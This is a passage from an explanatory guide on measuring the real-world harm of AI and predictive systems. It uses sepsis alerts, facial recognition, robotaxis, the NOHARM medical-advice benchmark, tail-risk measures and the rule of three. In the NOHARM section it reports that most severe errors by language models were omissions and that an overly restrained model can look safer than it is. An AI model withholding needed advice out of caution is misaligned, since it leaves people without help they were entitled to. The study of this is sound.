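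Some researchers prefer scores that do not depend on the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for choosing language models that grade other models' answers. Model A's balanced accuracy is 0.89 in all three populations. But the score stays constant because the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm changes with the base rate. One miss lowers the score as much as 999 false alarms at a base rate of 0.1%, and as much as 9 at a base rate of 10%.

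### What reweighting can repair

If only the base rate has changed, a clinic can work out the model's precision without a new test by putting its own base rate into the formula for precision, along with the recall and false positive rate from the old test. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that sampling error in those two rates can affect the result a good deal when positive cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, for example, halving Model A's false positive rate would nearly double its precision.

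The clinic can correct the model's probabilities too. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies by the odds of disease in the new population, and divides by the odds in the old one. Suppose a model calibrated for a population with a 1% base rate gives someone a 10% chance of being sick. If the base rate in the new population is 10%, the person's odds rise from 1:9 to 11:9, which is a probability of 55%.

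*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) discusses a related correction called prevalence calibration, which recalculates scores as though every class were equally common. This helps compare models scored on different test sets. It doesn't estimate harm in a clinic, where the share of patients with the disease is unlikely to be half.

All these corrections assume that the model receives the same kind of data about sick people in the clinic as in the test, and likewise for healthy people. A new base rate is only one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between a system's test data and the data it receives in use. Baygin and colleagues state that their results do not describe other kinds.

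In a clinic for people with symptoms, the assumption would probably fail for both recall and the false positive rate. Recall might rise because patients with cancer might have larger tumours, which are easier to see. The false positive rate would probably rise because many patients without cancer would have other conditions that resemble it. The size of these changes can't be calculated from the old counts, so the clinic would need to test the model on its own patients.

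### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

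At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. Its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. These counts give an accuracy of about 80%, while a rule that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged in total.

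Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's definition was less meaningful to hospitals and patients, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

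Michigan's result was not an outlier. A *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

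Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria and ignored scores produced after a patient had met those criteria. To compare sites, they set each site's threshold to give 60% recall.

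| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the field results, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Even so, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A hospital that acted on every alert would have to check 21 to 35 of them to find one case that developed within 12 hours.

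Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count (last row of the table). At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%.

The four sites also show that reweighting can give a badly wrong estimate. If Michigan had combined MetroHealth's recall and false positive rate with its own base rate of 4.1%, it would have expected a precision of about 39%, three times the 13% it got. Michigan's patients differed in more than their base rate. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and that specialist centres such as Michigan treat more complex cases. The sites also used versions of the model adjusted to their own patients.

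The study does not show whether the model saved lives, because the researchers did not design it to measure that.

### Changes in what users do

Alerts can distort the measurement by changing doctors' behaviour. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order antibiotics and a test for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient becomes more likely to count as a case and the alert looks correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they think the effect was probably small because recorded sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals already used alerts from the first version.

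People can also fail to get good results from a system that does well when tested alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

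Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, users left relevant details out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

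Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another language model played the patient predicted these failures. The three models date from 2024. Current ones may be better at asking for missing details, but finding out would take another trial with real users.

### Groups hidden by an average

A model can also behave differently for different people in the same population. Suppose a test set has 9,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another, and the developer replaces an old model with a new one:

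| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the larger group | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
| Errors in the smaller group | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% |

Overall accuracy rises while the smaller group's error rate doubles. Disaggregated evaluation, which means calculating scores separately for each group, reveals the change.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to the method in 2018 with *Gender Shades*. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial programs that classified each person as a man or a woman. Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

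Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software that police use and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, and the software looks for similar faces among pictures of people whom police have detained. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police pictures. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, or 99.9%.

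The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so that any match would be false. In these searches, the result depended on the threshold, which in this software is a minimum similarity score. At 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database.

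Choosing between these thresholds means trading misses against false alarms, as in cancer screening, except that the two errors harm different people. A false match may bring an innocent person in the database under suspicion, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved. Liberty Investigates reports in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces complained that a measure addressing the bias produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued against it.

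Whether a false match does harm depends on what officers do with it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says trained users and investigators must check every match by eye and look for other evidence. It also says the government has bought a replacement algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Guardian*, reports that police inspectors later found gaps in the human checks. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

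The laboratory's percentages may not apply to police work either. The police database holds about 19 million pictures, over 100 times as many as the test database, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

Disaggregated evaluation works only for groups that somebody has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes hidden stratification, in which data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's performance and patients' outcomes. For example, the label "collapsed lung" may cover both patients who already have a chest drainage tube and patients who have not been treated. A model that has learned to detect the tube will score well on the treated patients but may miss the untreated ones, whom doctors most need to find. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20%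 on clinically important subsets.

It describes three ways to look for such subsets: experts can add finer labels to the test set, examine the model's errors for a pattern, or use an algorithm to sort the cases into clusters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. Clusters based on a network's internal representation of the images may therefore not separate out the scans it classifies badly.

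### Exposure and the baseline

The number of people affected by a system's errors depends on how much the system is used as well as on its error rate. In live facial recognition, police cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% for London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. At that rate, the 4.6 million faces that police scanned across England and Wales in 2024 would produce about 14 false alerts. Police also ran 252,798 searches on stored photographs that year. If 1% of those searches had produced a false lead, there would have been about 2,500 false leads.

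A system can have a low false positive rate and still not be useful. In London, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 facial recognition alerts were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. A trial on the city's railways had a similar false positive rate, but Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

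Judging whether a system has raised or lowered risk also requires a baseline, the harm that would have occurred without it. NIST says that managing the risk of AI that supports or replaces human work requires such a comparison, but that the comparison is hard to standardise because AI systems and people do tasks differently.

Model A is 98% accurate in the original screening population, but whether it reduces harm depends on what it replaces. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as 100, the model causes 2,180 units. Having no screening causes 10,000 units, so the model reduces harm by 78% if there was no screening before. If it replaces a doctor who would have missed 10 cancers and raised 300 false alarms, a total of 1,300 units, it increases harm by 68%.

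Good baselines can take a lot of work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared the robotaxi company Waymo with human drivers in four US cities. US rules required self-driving car companies to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from several companies were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the vehicles look more than four times as dangerous as counting only that 22%.

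Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

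A system can be safer than its baseline and still do more harm in total as its use grows. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and estimates that at 4 million miles a week it prevents about one such crash every 8 days. Those figures imply that its cars are still involved in about four such crashes a year. At the same rate, ten times the mileage would lead to about 40. That would still be a reduction if the extra trips replaced human driving, but not if they were journeys that nobody would otherwise have made.

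### When many institutions use the same model

Error rates also don't show whether errors fall on the same people each time. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model with the same data and threshold, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank's error rate and the total number of wrong refusals are the same in both cases, but when the banks share a model, an applicant wrongly refused by one cannot get a loan from any of the others.

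Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising, in 2021, the concern that when institutions share a model, their errors become perfectly correlated and society loses the benefit of several independent decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. This suggests a partial remedy, because banks could use different models without becoming less accurate.

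Correlation is harder to measure when institutions use different but similar models. Two models may fail on the same applicants because they share training data, or because those applicants are hard for anyone to judge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and cases the analyst includes. Some estimates nearly disappear under different choices. This is less of a problem when institutions run the same model, because it makes identical errors on identical inputs.

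When many organizations share a model, it can fail everywhere at once. If 700 hospitals each use a separate model with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, about seven hospitals will have a failure in a typical year. If all 700 share one model with the same 1% chance, none of them has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all of them do in the remaining year. The average is seven failures a year in both cases.

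## Severity of errors and the size of the worst losses

In the screening example, setting k = 100 gave every missed cancer the same weight. But some cancers grow so slowly that finding them a year later changes nothing, while others kill within the year. The figure of 100 can only be an average over both kinds. It doesn't show which cancers a model tends to miss, or how bad the worst year could be.

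### Errors in the same cell of the confusion matrix

Suppose that 90 of the 100 sick people in the screening programme have a slow-growing cancer and 10 have an aggressive one. Missing a slow cancer does 10 units of harm and missing an aggressive one does 910, which averages out at 100. Model A misses 20 people and raises 180 false alarms at 1 unit each. Its total harm depends on whom it misses:

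| Cancers missed | Harm from misses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 slow | 200 | 380 |
| 18 slow, 2 aggressive | 2,000 | 2,180 |
| 10 slow, 10 aggressive | 9,200 | 9,380 |

All three rows have the same confusion matrix, and therefore the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but the harm in the last row is about 25 times that in the first. The middle row matches the 2,180 units calculated earlier because its missed patients are a representative sample of the sick. Real models often miss one kind of case more than another, as the X-ray model did when it learned to detect chest tubes and missed untreated patients.

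Severity also depends on the task. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Mismatches* that moderately good speech recognition is enough for voicemail, since people can usually follow the message despite some errors. It is not enough for court records, where the exact wording matters and a wrong word can change a witness's testimony.

The usual remedy is severity weighting, in which testers sort errors into grades, give each grade a weight, and add up the weights instead of counting the errors. This extends the formula for expected harm from two kinds of error to more. Someone has to assign the grades and choose the weights, which takes a lot of work, as a benchmark for medical advice shows.

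### How NOHARM grades medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 real cases at Stanford Health Care in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties. A July 2026 revision adds 1,000 variants that change details of a case but not the right advice.

For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Eight language models suggested 17,278 actions, both good and bad. After the researchers merged duplicates, physicians checked the remaining 4,249.

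Three physicians from a panel of 29 then independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings in total. The scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which raters judge whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, with the World Health Organization's definitions of how severe a harm is. A rating near 9 means that leaving the action out could seriously harm the patient, and a rating near 1 means that carrying it out could. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. In the 2025 version, the researchers counted an error as severe only if all the raters graded it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade.

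An AI system can therefore lower its precision by recommending a harmful action (an error of commission) or lower its recall by leaving out an appropriate one (an error of omission). The revised version gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, and combines the weighted precision and recall into a severity-weighted F1.

Suppose a patient needs three actions, and omitting them would do mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. One assistant omits only the action whose absence does mild harm, another omits only the one whose absence does severe harm, and neither recommends anything harmful. Both have an unweighted F1 of 0.80, because each found two of the three actions. If the severity weights replace the counts in the formula, the first assistant scores 64/65, or 0.98, and the second scores 18/42, or 0.43.

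### What the AI systems scored

Wu and colleagues report mainly on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Fortune (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models tested. The systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for a policy of doing nothing for any patient.

| | Cases with a potentially severe error | Equivalent to one case in |
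|---|---|---|
| Best clinical tool | 2.9% | 34 |
| Worst language model | 24.6% | 4 |
| Do nothing | 37% | 2.7 |

The clinical tools had the lowest rates. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool, LiSA, had both the 2.9% rate and the highest severity-weighted F1, 86.15%. AMBOSS advertises this as first place, ahead of three named competitors, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools.

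More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that only checks whether a model's statements are correct would miss most of them, and a cautious model that recommends little can look safer than it is. In the 2025 version, safety was highest for models that were neither very restrained nor very free with their recommendations. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained made its advice safer, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice less safe. In that version, a model's results on general AI benchmarks also did not reliably predict how safe its medical advice was.

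Wu and colleagues warn that the scores measure what experts judged could happen if somebody followed the advice exactly as written, not clinical event rates. A doctor might notice the missing test, or the patient might come back a week later. The cases are also unusual, since a doctor had found each one puzzling enough to consult a specialist. The researchers chose ten per specialty without trying to match how common each problem is.

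*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) uses the NOHARM results to warn the public about AI health advice. It reports that GPT 5.5, the best of the commonly used models, gave responses with potential for severe harm "almost one in ten times" (8.9% of cases). The figure is right for NOHARM's cases, but these are doctors' questions about difficult patients, so it doesn't show how often the public gets dangerous advice. The risk to the public could be lower, since many everyday questions, such as those about a sore throat, are easier. It could also be higher, since people without medical training may leave out important details, as Bean and colleagues found.

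### What physicians scored

The revised NOHARM paper includes a randomised study of 101 US physicians who were not specialists in the cases they saw. Each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans with the same severity-weighted F1.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the condition without it. The gap between physicians who used AI and those who did not was larger, but it is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use AI.

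Even with a chatbot's help, physicians scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They sent the chatbot an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the chatbot as they had used it. But these plans were hypothetical, and a doctor who accepts every suggestion may stop looking for the bad ones.

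An earlier randomised trial shows why severity should be reported separately. *Better Together* (2025), a news release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC) in Boston, reports that physicians with a chatbot scored significantly higher on hypothetical cases than physicians without one. Potential for mild to moderate harm was present in 3.7% of responses with the chatbot and 5.3% without it, but potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups. The improvement in the overall score therefore gave little information about the risk of death or permanent injury.

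### Who sets the weights

NOHARM's physicians decided which errors were severe, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights that make a severe error count 24 times as much as a mild one. To find weights that kept the ranking of models stable, they tried a grid of weights and compared the ranking from each combination with the rankings at neighbouring points on the grid. They then took the lowest weights at which the average agreement reached 0.95 on Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical. At 0.95, about one pair of models in 40 changes order.

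This is a sensible precaution, because a ranking that changed with every small adjustment would be worthless. But it says nothing about patients. It also tests only small steps, and small changes can add up over a longer distance. The 2025 version used weights of 1, 5 and 25, so five moderate errors were as bad as one severe error, where the revised version needs only three. Consider two invented models:

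| | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Total at weights 1, 5, 25 | Total at weights 1, 8, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 4 | 150 | 176 |
| Model Y | 22 | 1 | 135 | 200 |

Model Y is safer under the 2025 weights and Model X is safer under the 2026 weights, although both sets came from the same research group. A patient who would accept almost any number of moderate harms to avoid a severe one would choose Model Y regardless of which weights were used.

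Weighting the errors also does not remove F1's built-in trade-off between misses and false alarms, which no physician on the panel chose. If the weighted counts go into the ordinary formula, a severe omission lowers the score about 1.3 times as much as a severe commission when the score is 0.86, and three times as much when it is 0.5.

Relabelling cases can matter more than reweighting errors. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* describes its benchmark, which tests, among other things, whether models recognise patients who need urgent care. At first, a case counted as urgent if any of its three leading diagnoses was a severe disease, however ill the patient seemed. Clinicians then noticed that some answers marked wrong looked right. Cortico had two AI reviewers check 150 cases against the medical literature, settled their 28 disagreements by hand, and changed the rule. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick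 fell from first and second on an early leaderboard to 9th and 19th on the new one. Cortico had also added new cases and newer models, so the relabelling may explain only part of the fall.

Outside medicine, raters often have less information. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. That research found that the database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because the reports were incomplete. Vei and colleagues therefore propose ranking harms from least to most severe without specifying how much worse one is than another. Their ordering of harm categories stayed stable when they added noise to the ratings.

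Severity rankings are easier to agree on than numerical weights, but an estimate of expected harm needs weights. A ranking can show that a severe error is worse than a moderate one, but not whether it is worse than 18 moderate errors. Someone choosing between a system that makes many moderate errors and one that makes a few severe ones needs that comparison.

### Why expected harm hides the worst losses

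Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages applies even if the weights are perfect. A guaranteed loss of 10,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 have the same expected loss, but only the second could bankrupt a company with 50,000 in the bank.

A loss curve distinguishes a certain loss of 10,000 from a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000. For every amount x, it shows the probability that the loss will be larger than x. For the certain loss, the curve stays at 100% up to 10,000 and then drops to zero. For the gamble, it stays at 1% up to 1,000,000 and then drops to zero. The curves have different shapes, but the area under each is the expected loss, which is 10,000 in both cases.

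People in finance often summarise tail risk with one of two numbers. Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount x such that the loss is x or less with a probability of at least 95%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

| | Certain loss of 10,000 | 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
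| VaR, 95% | 10,000 | 0 |
| CVaR, 95% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| CVaR, 99% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A gamble with a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 looks harmless when measured by value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level. Its VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the possible loss were a billion. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here those cases consist of the 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 and a 4% chance of losing nothing, so the CVaR is 200,000.

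The same calculation applies to the 700 hospitals, which average seven failures a year whether they share one model or each use their own. With separate models, VaR at 95% is 12 hospitals and CVaR is about 13, so even a bad year is not much worse than a normal one. With a shared model, CVaR rises to 140 but VaR falls to zero, so a regulator who looked only at VaR would prefer the shared model.

Severity-weighted scores can also hide the largest losses. The 2025 version of NOHARM calculated safety for each case as

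safety = 1 − min(25, total weight of the errors) / 25

so a case with one severe error scored zero, and so did a case with ten. The cap stops one terrible answer from dominating the average. That helps when ranking models, but a terrible answer is exactly what someone studying tail risk wants to find.

### An AI value at risk

Luis Enríquez, a law and risk specialist at the University of Lille, tried to apply this kind of analysis to AI systems in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*. In his example, criminals tamper with the data behind a hiring system so that it favours men over women.

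Enríquez uses FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a model from information security that splits yearly loss into how often attacks succeed and how much each successful attack costs. An attack succeeds when the attacker's capability exceeds the system's "resistance strength", both measured on a percentage scale. A successful attack always causes a primary loss (here, lost productivity) and sometimes a secondary loss (fines and court judgments).

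| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Resistance strength | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Productivity loss per success | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of fines or judgments | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines or judgments | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range, calculates the resulting loss for one year, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The average annual loss was $55,884. One simulated year in ten had a loss below $30,743, and one in ten had a loss above $87,879.

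The system's accuracy enters only through resistance strength, which Enríquez says should reflect security controls and the AI system's accuracy and robustness. But the range of 10% to 30% doesn't come from any test, and Enríquez doesn't use the accuracy and recall calculated earlier for ten synthetic patients here. The paper has no rule for how the range should change if accuracy rose from 80% to 99%.

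In this example, the range for resistance strength hardly affects the expected loss, because the attackers' capability is nearly always above it and almost every attack succeeds. The paper's formula for the average of a range is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6, which gives 5.17 attacks a year and a cost of $10,833 per successful attack, including the chance of fines. If every attack succeeded, as it would with no resistance at all, the average annual loss would be about $55,970, which is within 0.2% of the simulated figure. Only a large improvement in resistance would noticeably reduce the loss. Raising the most likely resistance to 50%, with a range of 40% to 60%, would halve it to about $28,000.

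Accuracy may also be a poor measure of resistance strength, because resistance strength concerns deliberate attacks and a standard accuracy test uses data that nobody has tampered with. Enríquez acknowledges that a hiring system can apply its classification metrics properly and still choose the wrong people because the data were contaminated.

Enríquez calculates value at risk (VaR) by discarding the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated years, because the distribution was unstable at both ends, and taking the 95th percentile of the rest. The result is $81,589, which the paper calls the worst annual loss at the 95% level. This is lower than the $87,879 that losses in the original simulation exceeded in one year out of ten. The 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of the whole (10 + 0.95 × 80), so about 140 of the 1,000 simulated years had losses above $81,589.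 An ordinary 95% VaR would be above $87,879, and CVaR would be higher still. Running more simulations would have made the ends of the distribution more stable without discarding the years with the largest losses, which matter most.

The input ranges also exclude the largest losses. They allow at most ten attacks a year, each costing up to $22,000, so no simulated year can exceed $220,000, even if a court awarded damages to every woman the system had rejected. The simulation counts the women's own losses only as fines and judgments the company might pay.

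A test score can enter a simulation like this more directly. If a tenth of Model A's misses at the screening clinic are aggressive cancers, it would miss two aggressive cancers in an average year of 10,000 screenings. If cases occur independently, it would miss five or more in about one year in 19, and those misses alone would do at least 4,550 units of harm. A model with half as many misses would have such a year about once in 270 years. In this example, better recall reduces both the average harm and the chance of a very bad year, by amounts that anyone can check.

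The simulation should also include the sampling error in Model A's recall, which could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. The clinic would have to add failures that affect many patients at once, such as those caused by the switch to new scanners. These failures would probably cause the largest losses.

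## Rare failures and the number of tests needed to see them

The range of 71% to 87% for Model A's recall is a 95% confidence interval. The model found 80 of the 100 sick people in the test, but with another 100 sick people the count would have come out a little differently. Statisticians calculate the interval by a method that, over many repeated tests, would capture the true rate 95% of the time. For a rate p measured on n cases, the interval extends in each direction by roughly

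1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This is about 8 percentage points for Model A's recall and about 0.3 points for its accuracy, which was measured on 10,000 people. Halving an interval takes four times as many cases.

The formula does not work when a system has no failures in a test. With p = 0 the interval has zero width, which would imply that 20 correct answers in a row prove a system perfect. Developers hope for this result on the most serious errors, so they need another way to interpret it.

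### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in keyhole operations.

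If a system passes 500 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 6,000 failures in a million uses. This figure is the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n after n tests with no failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 470,000 tests in total.

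The system also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A system that just meets a target of one failure in 100,000 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. A system ten times as reliable would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs.

The 3/n bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, describes regulatory guidance that uses 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in trials but that patients reported later. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

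The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. If the 500 items are ten rewordings each of 50 questions, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the run counts as only 50 tests and the bound is 6%. If the grader catches only half the failures, the bound for 500 independent items doubles to 1.2%.

### Failure targets in industry and aviation

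Safety engineers set reliability targets in two forms. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they limit the probability that it fails when needed. For equipment in frequent or constant use, they limit the number of failures per hour. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the boundary between the two at one demand a year.

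The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety equipment into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A manual from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives their limits for occasional use. The aircraft and train targets in the table come from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and the nuclear targets come from its sequel, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). The last column applies the rule of three.

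| Target | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Protection system, Sizewell B nuclear plant | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system, proposed UK EPR reactor | 1 in 1 billion demands | 3 billion demands |
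| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion hours | about 340,000 years |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in 1 trillion hours | about 340 million years |

A clean run of 500 items would support the failure rate for SIL 2 but not SIL 3.

The airliner figure starts from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this lower rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a given system over 30 years.

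If people use an AI service 1,000 times an hour and it fails once in 100,000 uses, it fails every 100 hours on average. That is ten million times the airliner rate, although few of those failures would be as serious as a plane crash.

### The argument that testing cannot show very low rates

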